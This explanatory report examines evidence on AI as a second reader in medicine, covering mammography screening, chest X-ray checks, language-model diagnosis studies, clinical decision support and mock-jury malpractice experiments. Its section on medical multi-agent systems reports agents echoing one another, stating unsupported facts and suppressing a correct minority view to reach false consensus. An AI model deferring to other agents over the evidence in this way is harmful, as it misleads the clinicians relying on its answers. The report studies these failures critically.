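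For about two-thirds of women, the Danish service therefore uses AI much like a second reader. By the end of 2022, it had handled 53,438 screenings this way. Radiologists recalled 215 of these women despite the AI's low score, and 14 had cancer. In all 14, the radiologist had noticed something new or changed since the previous mammogram, and the AI had no earlier images to compare.

In *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues compared 60,751 women screened in the year or so before AI was introduced with 58,246 screened in the 11 months after. Detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women, recalls fell from 3.09% to 2.46%, and radiologists did 33.5% fewer readings.

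AI may have helped to reduce recalls, but the rate might have fallen anyway. According to Vejborg's figures, the programme recalled 2.5% of women in its previous screening round, from 2018 to 2020. The recall rate with AI was therefore about normal, and the rate in the comparison year was unusually high.

Women screened after the change had also waited longer since their last screen, a median of 993 days compared with 845 before it, which gave tumours almost five more months to grow. Vejborg splits the detection rates by length of gap to allow for this. Among women who had waited between 2.33 and 2.66 years, detection rose from 6.4 to 9.6 per 1,000, so the longer gap probably does not explain the whole increase. But most women screened after the change had waited longer than 2.66 years. In the group with the longest gaps, the detection rate before the change is too imprecise (95% interval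 0.8 to 12.5 per 1,000) for the comparison to show much.

The service also raised the threshold for single reading in May 2022, so "with AI" covers two different arrangements. The recall rate was 2.72% before that change and 2.29% after it.

RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* notes that the minimum follow-up of 180 days was too short to count missed cancers properly. A larger before-and-after study of 270,974 women, also led by Lauritzen, included interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screens. Sensitivity rose from 69.7% before AI to 73.3% with it. The interval cancer ratio fell from 30.3% to 26.7%, but this is the same result, because the ratio is the share of cancers that screening missed, or 100% minus sensitivity. Given these sensitivities, the detection rates of 6.5 per 1,000 women before AI and 7.8 with it imply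 about 2.8 interval cancers per 1,000 in both periods. Sensitivity improved because screening found more cancers, and the abstract's figures do not indicate that interval cancers became less common.

A change in the mix of patients can mislead even more than a change in timing. *Early Results of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer* compares 24,373 mammograms read before a service introduced AI with 6,803 read afterwards. In 2017 and 2018, 87% to 88% of the service's mammograms were for screening. From 2019 to 2021, only about half were, and the rest were diagnostic examinations, in which cancer is much more common. Overall detection was higher in 2021 than in either of the two previous years, but among women aged 50 to 74 it was lower. With only four to seven invasive cancers a year in that age group, neither result is much evidence about the AI.

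### Checking finished reports outside breast screening

Most X-rays and biopsies get only one human reader. A hospital that can't afford a second could have an AI read every case after the clinician, and get another human opinion only when the two disagree.

Vutukuri, Awasthi and colleagues built RADAR, a system of this kind for chest X-rays (*Beyond the First Read*, 2025). It targets findings that are visible but overlooked, which they say account for 60% to 80% of mistakes in interpretation. The radiologist first marks every abnormality with a box. An image-recognition model then draws its own boxes, and the software discards any that touch one of the radiologist's. The radiologist sees the remaining boxes and can accept, reject or ignore them.

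Suppose a radiologist marks an enlarged heart but overlooks a small lump near the top of the left lung. The model draws a box around each. Its box around the heart is removed because it overlaps the radiologist's, and its box around the lump becomes an alert. In RADAR, the same radiologist then decides whether the lump is real. Under parallel review, the alert would go to a colleague, who would confirm the lump and have the report corrected. Someone would also have to tell the doctor who ordered the X-ray, since that doctor may already have acted on the original report.

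The overlap rule misses two kinds of error. If the lump lay behind the enlarged heart, where lumps are easy to overlook, the model's box would touch the radiologist's and no alert would appear. There would also be no alert if the radiologist marked the right area but named the wrong disease.

RADAR has been tested only in the laboratory. Vutukuri and colleagues took X-rays that Vietnamese radiologists had already marked and deleted one mark from about 30% of the abnormal images to simulate oversights. The system found 78% of the deleted findings, and 44% of its alerts were correct, or about 2.3 alerts for each error found.

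A hospital should expect many more alerts per error than in the test, because real oversights are rarer. If half of the test images were normal, as the paper's data suggest, the system raised about 15 false alerts per 100 images. If 1 report in 100 contained an overlooked finding, colleagues would review about 20 alerts for each error they corrected. Real errors are also harder to find than simulated ones, because each deleted mark was for something a radiologist had seen. The AI may well miss a finding that a radiologist overlooked.

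A pathology laboratory could run the same check on prostate biopsies that a pathologist has reported as benign. One advantage over radiology is that the laboratory keeps the tissue, so a second pathologist who doubts an alert can order more sections or special stains and often settle the question within days. But one patient's biopsy commonly consists of about 12 samples, and each can trigger a false alarm. If the AI wrongly flagged 2% of benign samples, independently of one another, about 22% of patients without cancer would have at least one alert. The laboratory would therefore need a much stricter threshold for each sample than the 2% figure alone suggests.

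### What a service should monitor

In the European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations, published in *ESR Essentials*, Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) call surveillance mandatory after AI is introduced, and name recall, biopsy and cancer detection rates as results to follow. These rates are necessary, but they change slowly when something goes wrong and don't show which part of the process is at fault. A service that uses AI to check its readers also needs more specific measures.

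The service should count disagreements in which only the AI was suspicious separately from those in which only the human reader was. In PRAIM, the first kind was about 37 times as likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis, and a combined rate would hide this difference. A sudden change in the rate of either kind may mean that new equipment or a software update has shifted the AI's scores, as new machines probably did in the study by Kelly and colleagues. The service also needs to record which version of the AI read each case, because updates can be frequent. Vara updated its models three times during PRAIM.

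**Overruling by each reader.** Comparing how often radiologists reject alerts could identify those who reject every alert, and so get no benefit from the AI, or accept every alert, and so no longer check it. But each radiologist may receive too few alerts for a fair comparison. In PRAIM, 110 radiologists received 2,233 alerts over 20 months, about one a month each. If a radiologist rejected 10 out of 20 alerts, their true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. A service would need several years of alerts, or a set of test cases with known outcomes, to judge an individual radiologist.

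The reasons for overruling the AI would also be useful. Schiaffino and colleagues say that radiologists may overrule it without explaining why in the report. A service could follow that advice and still record the reason in a log separate from the patient's record, which could help improve the software.

In PRAIM, the median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged as normal, 30 seconds for those with no tag and 99 seconds for those in the safety net. An extra minute or so matters little in screening. In a hospital, the time from the image to the final decision, including any wait for a colleague, matters more than reading time. If the AI catches a missed collapsed lung but the alert sits in a queue overnight, the patient doesn't benefit.

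Cases the AI could not read should stay in the totals, with the reason for each failure, because GEMINI's gain looked much larger without them. The reasons also matter for fairness, because some groups, such as women with breast implants, may regularly go without the extra check.

None of the measures so far can reveal a parallel error. To find one before the patient falls ill, someone has to recheck cases that the human and the AI both cleared.

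In breast screening, a random sample of cases where the human readers and the AI agreed would contain very few avoidable errors. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* covers 306,839 mammograms from three English services. The AI flagged 152 of the 379 interval cancers, leaving 227 that neither the human readers nor the AI caught, or about 1 in 1,350 women screened. If the same share of these were clearly missed as in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (8 of 46), reviewers would have to reread roughly 8,000 agreed cases to find one avoidable error.

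Random sampling is more practical where errors are more common. If 1 in 100 agreed chest X-ray reports contained an overlooked finding, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one such report. The reviewers could also miss the finding, so the service should mix in some cases with known abnormalities, without identifying them, to measure how many the reviewers miss.

A screening service can find more errors with the same size of sample by choosing cases that are more likely to contain one. It could reread the images of women whose AI score was just below the threshold, and review the earlier images of every woman later diagnosed with cancer. The review of earlier images should check where the AI placed its marks, since in the study of 46 interval cancers it marked the cancer in 16 and the wrong place in 11. Part of the sample should remain random. Otherwise the service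 would rarely reread the images of women with the lowest AI scores, and would learn of any cancers among them only when the women developed symptoms or returned for their next screen.

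## Tests with language models: comparing diagnoses and advice

In breast screening, the human reader and the AI answer the same yes-or-no question, so a computer can tell whether they disagree. Language models usually give a ranked list of possible diagnoses or a plan for tests and treatment. A hospital that wants to arbitrate disagreements must first decide which differences between two such answers count.

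### When two answers count as the same

Suppose a woman comes to hospital with chest pain and breathlessness. The doctor lists pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung), pneumonia and pericarditis (inflammation around the heart). The AI lists pneumonia, pulmonary embolism and heart failure. The doctor and the AI disagree if the hospital compares only their first choices, but agree if it checks whether the doctor's first choice appears anywhere on the AI's list. They may also agree that she needs a CT scan but disagree about giving a blood thinner before the result.

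Comparing only the first diagnosis on each list sends many harmless differences to arbitration. Counting any overlap between the lists as agreement saves that work, but a doctor who sends the woman home with antibiotics would then count as agreeing with an AI that ranks a clot second. Comparing the recommended next steps as well would catch this disagreement.

Anyone comparing diagnoses also has to decide whether two differently written answers mean the same thing. Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, combined each patient's main and secondary diagnoses because models sometimes gave both correctly but in the opposite order. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, found that 9 of an AI's 111 apparent errors on acute abdominal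 pain differed from the recorded diagnosis only in wording or level of detail.

One advantage of open-ended answers is that a human and an AI who are both wrong may give different diagnoses, which sends the case to arbitration. In the worked example with correlated errors, both were wrong in 7.3% of cases. If they gave the same wrong diagnosis in half of these, about 3.7% of all cases would be wrong and not go to arbitration. In the other half, the arbitrator would still have to think of a diagnosis that neither had given to get the case right.

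Treatment plans are harder to compare than diagnoses because two different plans can both be good. One doctor may treat a suspected urinary infection at once and another may wait for the laboratory result, and for many patients either is reasonable. No diagnostic test can show which plan was better, so researchers usually use other doctors' opinions as the reference standard.

### How often physicians disagree

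HealthBench, a test set from OpenAI, contains conversations about health in which a language model has replied to a user. Physicians judged whether each reply met written criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians. The judgements covered 29,511 pairs of one reply and one criterion, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of these pairs.

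Physicians said yes 77% of the time, so two who answered at random at that rate would differ on about 35% of items. The physicians differed on 22.5%, which gives a chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of a little under 0.4. They were grading replies rather than diagnosing patients, so the 22.5% figure does not predict how many cases a hospital would have to arbitrate. But disagreement is more likely when an answer has several parts. If a plan involved five yes-or-no judgements and two physicians differed on each 22.5% of the time, independently, they would differ on at least one judgement in 72% of plans.

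Most of the variation in the physicians' judgements (81.8%) depended on the particular case or on chance. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and differences between physicians for only 2.4%, so a few unusually strict or lenient physicians do not explain the disagreement. A hospital therefore probably can't remove much disagreement by choosing its arbitrators more carefully.

Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of items when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% when medical knowledge itself was uncertain and 13.2% when there was no notable uncertainty. When a doctor and an AI disagree about an incomplete record, asking the patient another question may therefore help more than asking a third doctor. However, the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

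Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of items, so a split usually doesn't show which answer most physicians would choose. No physician judged the same item twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice. When the biopsy showed atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer), they repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. Some disagreements between a doctor and an AI would presumably also arise between that doctor's own readings a few months apart.

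### Ten models, ward doctors and specialists

Bassett and colleagues compared ten language models with the doctors at Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital, a large public hospital in Johannesburg. They collected 539 inpatient records, with scans, laboratory results and clinical notes, and had pairs of senior specialists review 300 of them. The two specialists studied each case separately and then agreed on a diagnosis, which became the reference standard. They saw the ward's diagnosis and one model's answer only after agreeing on theirs.

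The researchers chose 139 of the 300 cases roughly at random. The other 161 were those on which the ward and the models disagreed most. To find them, the researchers treated the ward's diagnosis as correct and estimated how safe it would be to follow each model's diagnosis instead. They classified a case as discordant if the average safety score was poor, even if the models also disagreed with one another. Hospitals could use a similar rule to decide which disagreements need arbitration, since it ignores differences that would not put the patient at risk.

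Scoring every answer by hand would have taken more than 10,000 judgements, so three language models did most of the scoring, on a scale from 1 to 5. All three were also among the ten models being tested, though the researchers found no sign that they favoured their own answers. The three models gave scores about a point lower than the specialists did, but their rankings of diagnoses were closer to the specialists' (a correlation of 0.68) than those of a second human panel were (0.40). That panel scored only 30 answers and did not see the patients' records.

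The models averaged between 2.87 and 3.35 on a combined score for the diagnosis, the list of alternatives and safety, while the ward doctors averaged 2.50. The doctors lost some points because they were busy and often had not written down any alternatives, but they also scored lower on the diagnosis itself (2.72, against 2.91 to 3.36 for the models). Depending on the model, 10% to 18% of answers scored low enough to suggest a serious risk to the patient, compared with 20% to 23% for the ward doctors.

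The models did not work independently of the people they outscored, because they read the ward doctors' notes and the radiologists' reports. The researchers first supplied the reports, by accident, as images too small to read. Of the seven models they ran with both versions, six scored higher with readable reports, by 0.09 to 0.37 points.

The models averaged 3.20 and the ward 2.63 on the randomly chosen cases, compared with 3.01 and 2.39 on the discordant cases. The gap was only slightly wider on the discordant cases, at 0.62 rather than 0.57. It should have been much wider if the specialists had nearly always sided with the models. The ward was probably right in a fair number of these cases, and in others the specialists may have agreed with neither side.

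The researchers then picked the 20 cases on which the models and the specialists disagreed most, 10 from internal medicine and 10 from paediatrics, and gave them to the two most senior panels. These panels saw the diagnoses from both the specialists and the models, much as an arbitrator would, and then made their own. The last column of the table uses the senior panels' diagnoses as the reference standard.

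| Whose diagnosis | Score against the specialist panels, 300 cases | Score against the senior panels, 20 cases |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1, the highest-scoring model | 3.35 | 3.29 |
| Average of the ten models | 3.10 | 2.93 |
| Specialist panels | Reference standard | 2.57 |
| Ward doctors | 2.50 | 2.25 |

Nine of the ten models scored higher than the specialists whose opinions had served as the reference standard, so some of the models' apparent errors in the main study were probably the specialists' errors. The evidence that models are better than specialists is much weaker. The test had 20 cases, and only GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro had more than a 95% probability of being better than the specialists on this kind of case.

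The way the researchers chose the cases also favours the models. Even excellent specialists make some mistakes, and the cases on which nearly every model contradicts them will include many of these. A random sample of 20 could have given a very different result. The senior panels also saw the models' answers before deciding, and several models giving the same diagnosis might have swayed them. Because the researchers selected for disagreement, they could not have found cases in which the specialists and the models made the same mistake.

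Still, these arbitrators were much more receptive to AI than the London pairs who dismissed most of its flags on women later found to have cancer. One likely reason is that every inpatient had an illness to identify, whereas most of the women flagged in London did not have cancer.

### Why agreement among AI agents is not a second opinion

Some developers try to get a second opinion from software alone. In a medical multi-agent system, several language models take on roles, such as cardiologist and radiologist, discuss a case and settle on an answer. If three agents were each wrong 15% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong in 0.3% of cases. If two of them just repeated the first agent's answer, all three would be wrong in 15% of cases, and their agreement would be no extra evidence that the answer was right.

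Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined how six such systems reached agreement. They ran the systems on 14,400 test cases made up of medical questions, some with images. Another AI, the auditor, checked the discussions for ten kinds of failure that the researchers had identified in earlier transcripts. The table lists seven.

| Failure | Share of cases |
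|---|---:|
| Agents repeated their first views instead of rechecking the evidence | 98.4% |
| An agent did not use the specialist knowledge its role required | 42.7% |
| The final answer relied on an agent's role rather than the evidence | 28.8% |
| Views contradicted each other from one round to the next | 18.5% |
| An agent reported a fact or a visual detail that the case did not support | 16.6% |
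| The final answer ignored contradictions in the reasoning | 5.5% |
| An incorrect consensus suppressed a correct minority view | 5.1% |

A false consensus often began with one agent's misreading. In one case an agent mistook the label on a specimen for a surgical clamp and concluded that the picture showed an operation. Later agents built on this description instead of checking the picture. When a system combined the opinions, it sometimes followed the majority, the agent with the most relevant title, or the previous round's conclusion, without checking which agent had read the evidence correctly. Reliance on titles grew from 35.3% at the first attempt to combine opinions to 68.8% at the third.

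The 98.4% is less serious than it sounds, because repeating a correct view does no harm. The auditor was also rather strict. Medical experts rejected 48 of the 200 reported failures they checked, so the more common failures may be less frequent than the table shows. But discussion did not reliably improve accuracy, and in many comparisons the group did worse than a single model that was already good at the task.

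Models from different companies are probably less likely to repeat one another's mistakes, but they are not independent. In the Johannesburg study, the correlation between two models' scores across cases was typically about 0.59, and it was generally higher between models from the same company. Some of this correlation may come from cases the specialists got wrong, where every model that gave the right answer would have scored badly.

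Zhu and colleagues advise clinicians to treat a unanimous AI recommendation as a preliminary hypothesis. They advise developers to show clinicians the agents' reasoning, remaining uncertainties and dissenting views. This would matter most in the 5.1% of cases where one agent had the right answer and the others overrode it. A doctor who saw only the final summary would not know that the agents had disagreed.

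### Checking a clinician's decisions in the background

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tested a language model as a check on its clinicians during ordinary visits. The tool, AI Consult, runs whenever a clinician finishes a section of the patient's electronic record, such as the history, the diagnosis or the prescription. It shows a green tick if the model finds no problem, a yellow bell that the clinician can open or ignore, or a red warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing but does not have to follow.

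Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Any hospital that arbitrates treatment decisions will have the same difficulty if the second opinion arrives after the patient has heard the first.

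*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics, where Penda randomly gave about half of the clinicians access to AI Consult. Physicians then graded the records of a random sample of visits without knowing which group each visit belonged to. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 35% of visits without AI Consult and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and 49% with it.

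Those rates are very high, partly because the graders judged the quality of the written record against a demanding standard. The graders also often disagreed, with a kappa of only 0.23 on whether a visit contained a diagnostic error. Random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups, so it does not explain the improvement. But AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, which may earn better grades even if patients get the same care. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, only about 39% answered. In the AI group, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

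The tool's final colour gave some indication of whether the graders would find an error:

| Share of visits with an error | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |
| Choice of tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |

The graders found a diagnostic error in one in five visits that the AI had marked green for diagnosis. Some of these findings must reflect inconsistent grading, but others were probably real errors that both the clinician and the AI had missed. The colour gave no indication of whether the clinician had chosen the right tests.

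AI Consult checks the clinician's work in the background, which isn't parallel review. The model reads the clinician's notes and decisions before giving its opinion, so the clinician can influence it, as in the experiments on who judges first. When the two disagree, the same clinician decides. At first, the final warning was still red in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same whether or not clinicians could see it. After Penda coached clinicians and began showing them how they compared with colleagues, the share fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the group that couldn't see the warnings. The clinicians who left the most warnings unresolved improved little, and an arbitrator would be most useful for their cases.

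Penda could measure this because the tool also ran in a "shadow mode" for clinicians without access and recorded its output without showing it to them. A hospital could use the same method to find out how many cases parallel review would send to arbitration, if it also hid the clinician's decisions from the model.

### Approving the AI's draft

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues tested another design, in which the AI talks to the patient first. The Google system, called guardrailed AMIE or g-AMIE, interviews the patient by text message but must not offer a diagnosis or individual advice. A second AI agent checks each message and removes any such advice. The system then writes a clinical note with its suggested diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician can read the full conversation, edit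 the note and the message, and either approve the message or arrange to speak to the patient.

The test used 60 invented cases with actors as patients. Two comparison groups, one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and the other of early-career physicians, did the same job as g-AMIE under the same restrictions. Experienced physicians reviewed all the work. Independent raters judged g-AMIE better than both groups at taking histories, summarising cases and proposing diagnoses and plans. The final decisions after physician review were also better when g-AMIE had written the draft. Review took less of a physician's time than a full consultation had in earlier research.

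The comparison was somewhat unfair to the clinicians, who do not normally interview patients without giving any advice. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates their performance. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better than the early-career physicians on many measures, perhaps because they were more used to this kind of interview. Actors working from a script may be easier to interview by text than sick people.

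g-AMIE's design is approval of a draft. The physician is responsible for the advice but sees the AI's diagnosis before forming an independent one, so the risk of automation bias is the same as when a radiologist starts with the AI's marks on the screen. Omissions are particularly easy to approve. One of g-AMIE's notes failed to mention that the patient might need to go into hospital, and nothing in a fluent draft alerts the reader to a missing sentence.

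The system could move closer to parallel review if the physician read the conversation and recorded a diagnosis before opening the AI's assessment. A colleague could then review any important difference. But both diagnoses would still be based on the same interview. If g-AMIE never asked about a recent long flight, the physician and the AI might both miss a clot in the patient's lung. The physician would have to be willing to call the patient with further questions, even when the two diagnoses agreed.

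### Letting software choose the cases a clinician sees

Parallel review and draft approval both need a clinician for every patient. Selective review saves more work by accepting the AI's diagnosis when it appears reliable and sending only the other patients to a clinician. Qiu and colleagues compared two ways of deciding which diagnoses to accept, using a small language model that a hospital can run on its own computers. The model questions a simulated patient, orders tests and proposes a diagnosis.

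One method repeats the whole consultation five times and accepts the diagnosis if the runs agree. The other runs it once, then has the same model review the history and test results with its earlier diagnosis and reasoning hidden. The model rates on a five-level scale whether this evidence is sufficient to support a diagnosis, and the software converts the probabilities it assigns to the five levels into a score between 0 and 1. Asking the model how confident it was worked less well, because it gave 1.0 or 0.95 for more than 60% of cases, which left no clear cutoff for accepting a diagnosis.

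The table shows what happened when the software accepted the half of cases that looked most reliable.

| Cases | AI correct, all cases | AI correct, accepted by evidence check | AI correct, accepted by five runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seven common acute conditions (551) | 84.0% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Acute abdominal pain (599) | 81.5% | 96.7% | 99.0% |
| Mixed specialties (274; 225 for five runs) | 48.2% | 55.5% | 63.1% |
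| Liver cancer, full records (181) | 92.3% | 98.9% | – |
| Liver cancer, radiologists' conclusions removed | 86.2% | 94.5% | – |
| Liver cancer, imaging reports removed | 79.0% | 84.6% | – |

For the common acute conditions, the evidence check did as well as five runs while using about a fifth of the computing. But if a hospital had 10,000 such patients and accepted half of the AI's diagnoses without a clinician's review, about 50 of the accepted diagnoses would be wrong.

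The evidence check fails when the evidence is good but the model misreads it. One patient with gallstones had an inflamed gallbladder, but the first run diagnosed only biliary colic, the pain that gallstones can cause without inflammation. The evidence score was high, so the software would have accepted the wrong answer. The other four runs gave the correct diagnosis, so comparing all five would have exposed the problem.

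Comparing repeated runs doesn't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. When radiologists' conclusions or whole imaging reports were missing, the model confused two kinds of liver cancer in several cases. It gave the same wrong answer across runs and rated the evidence as sufficient, so neither disagreement between runs nor the model's own rating would have sent these patients to a clinician.

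The range of possible answers also affects whether comparing runs can reveal errors. In the mixed-specialty cases, the model could name almost any disease. It was wrong in all five runs for 31 patients, but it gave five different diagnoses for 23 of them, so comparing the runs could flag those 23. In the liver cases, there was one obvious wrong answer to repeat, so comparing runs was less likely to reveal an error.

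Qiu and colleagues' main safeguard is a test on the hospital's own past cases before the software may accept any diagnosis. They first fix the share of cases to accept, then require that at least 95% of the accepted diagnoses be correct, after allowing for sampling error. If neither method passes, clinicians see every patient. In simulations, the mixed-specialty cases never passed, even when the requirement was lowered to 90%, and the liver cases with full records passed only 28% of the time.

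A test on past cases gives limited protection if the mix of patients changes. All the liver cases that the software accepted from the full records were hepatocellular carcinoma, the more common of the two cancers. When the researchers raised the rarer cancer's share to 20% or more, accuracy among accepted cases fell to about 95% or below. They therefore want hospitals to keep monitoring errors after launch, which would require clinicians to also diagnose some of the accepted patients without seeing the AI's answer.

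When the software sends a patient to a clinician, Qiu and colleagues recommend hiding the AI's diagnosis and reasoning by default, because the AI is most likely to be wrong in these cases. The clinician would see only the evidence and a warning that the AI's answer was unreliable. This part of the process would be parallel review if the clinician recorded a diagnosis and the hospital then compared it with the AI's. The researchers have not tried this process with clinicians or measured how long the reviews would take.

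## Mock-jury and expert experiments on blame

Parallel review records what the clinician and the AI each concluded. If a clinician overrules an AI that turns out to be right and the patient comes to harm, the patient's lawyers can use the record against the clinician. Few malpractice cases involving medical AI have gone to trial, and most malpractice claims settle out of court, so researchers have studied such disputes with invented cases.

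In a vignette experiment, each participant reads a short description of a malpractice case and judges the doctor. Researchers randomly assign participants to versions that differ in some feature, such as whether the AI noticed the disease. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so if one group judges the doctor more harshly, that feature is the likely cause.

### The penalty for overruling a correct AI

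Participants in a 2025 NEJM AI study read about a radiologist who was sued for missing either a brain bleed or cancer. They decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and a "no" meant siding with the patient. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that 652 people judged the brain bleed case and 682 the cancer case, each reading one of five versions.

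Some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong. When the AI had missed the abnormality, they read that 1% of the scans it calls clear are abnormal (its false omission rate). When it had found the abnormality, they read that 50% of its flags are false alarms (its false discovery rate).

| Version of the case | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, cancer |
|---|---:|---:|
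| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, error rate given | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, error rate given | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain bleed case, participants sided with the patient much more often if the AI had found the bleed the radiologist missed than if there was no AI (P = 0.01). If the AI had also missed the bleed, there was no clear difference from having no AI (P = 0.33). Telling participants the AI's false discovery rate removed the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. In the cancer case, it lowered the share siding with the patient by only 5.6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance with about 136 people in each group.

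Michael Bernstein, the study's lead author, suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that people tend to think AI is "magic and gets everything perfect", and become more sympathetic to radiologists when they learn otherwise. This explanation fits the effect of the 50% figure, but it fits the 1% figure less well, because an AI that is wrong about only one clear result in 100 sounds very reliable. Participants may have thought it reasonable for a radiologist to agree with such a system.

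Far more than 50% of AI flags in breast screening are false. In the German study of AI as a third reader, screening found cancer in 10 of the 861 women flagged by the AI alone. Jurors who heard that figure might be very forgiving of a radiologist who dismissed a flag, but the mock-jury study did not test a false-flag rate nearly that high.

### Reading the scan before seeing the flag

The same research group then tested whether how the radiologist works also affects blame. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues released the study as a preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, and published it in *Nature Health* in March 2026.

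In the vignette, a 50-year-old comes to an emergency department with signs of a possible stroke. The doctors want to give t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but can worsen bleeding, so they first order a CT scan of the brain. The AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleeding. The patient receives the drug, and the bleed causes irreversible brain damage.

AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that the 282 participants first read that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use in the circumstances. Each participant then read one of two versions of the case. In the single-read version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. In the double-read version, the radiologist interpreted the scan without the AI, then again with the AI's flag, and reached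 the same wrong conclusion both times.

In the single-read group, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) in the double-read group (P = 0.0002). The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from these counts, is about 11 to 33 percentage points. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the single-read group as almost 50% more likely to side with the patient, but by these counts it was 41% more likely.

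The double-read radiologist missed the bleed twice, yet received less blame. The 52.9% is close to the 56.3% who sided with the patient in the earlier study when there was no AI. Reading the scan first may remove the extra blame for contradicting the AI and leave only the blame for missing the bleed. This comparison is weaker evidence than the one between the two randomised groups because it draws on two separate experiments.

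In the double-read version, the radiologist looked twice and also formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. A third version, in which the radiologist looked twice with the AI's flag visible both times, would have shown which of these changes mattered. The difference is important for parallel review because the first reader forms an independent opinion but normally doesn't look again.

The study did not ask participants for their reasons. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward a deliberate process and see a single read as passively deferring to the AI. The deference explanation is hard to believe because the single-read radiologist contradicted the AI. Participants may just have thought that a radiologist who looked only once had not tried hard enough. It is also unknown whether a double read would reduce blame when the AI misses the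 abnormality too.

### Accepting or rejecting advice about treatment

Earlier experiments concerned treatment rather than diagnosis. Legal scholars had warned that malpractice law favours standard care, so a doctor who followed an AI's unusual advice would be more likely to lose a lawsuit. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this prediction on American adults in March 2020.

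In their vignette, a hospital's AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg) for a woman with ovarian cancer. The doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with higher ratings meaning less blame.

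Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American adults, German adults and German physicians. In the United States, lay jurors often hear experts hired by each side and then decide whether a doctor was negligent. German courts routinely appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often settle the question, so physicians' views matter more in Germany.

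| Participants | Standard advice accepted | Standard advice rejected | Nonstandard advice accepted | Nonstandard advice rejected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| US adults, 2020 (1,356) | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US adults, later study (1,202) | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults (1,358) | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German physicians (248) | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip.)

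All four groups thought it less reasonable to reject standard advice than to accept it. Both papers describe accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice as equivalent, but their test counted ratings as equivalent if they differed by up to half a standard deviation, or about 0.7 to 0.9 points on this scale. In 2020, participants rated accepting nonstandard advice 0.54 points higher than rejecting it, a statistically significant difference. The differences in the three later groups were smaller and not statistically significant. Rejecting the AI's nonstandard advice and giving standard care therefore gave doctors no clear protection.

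Tacconelli and colleagues say their American results replicate those of 2020. The direction is the same, but the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. Attitudes to AI may have changed, but the later study also recruited people through a different company and worded the question slightly differently.

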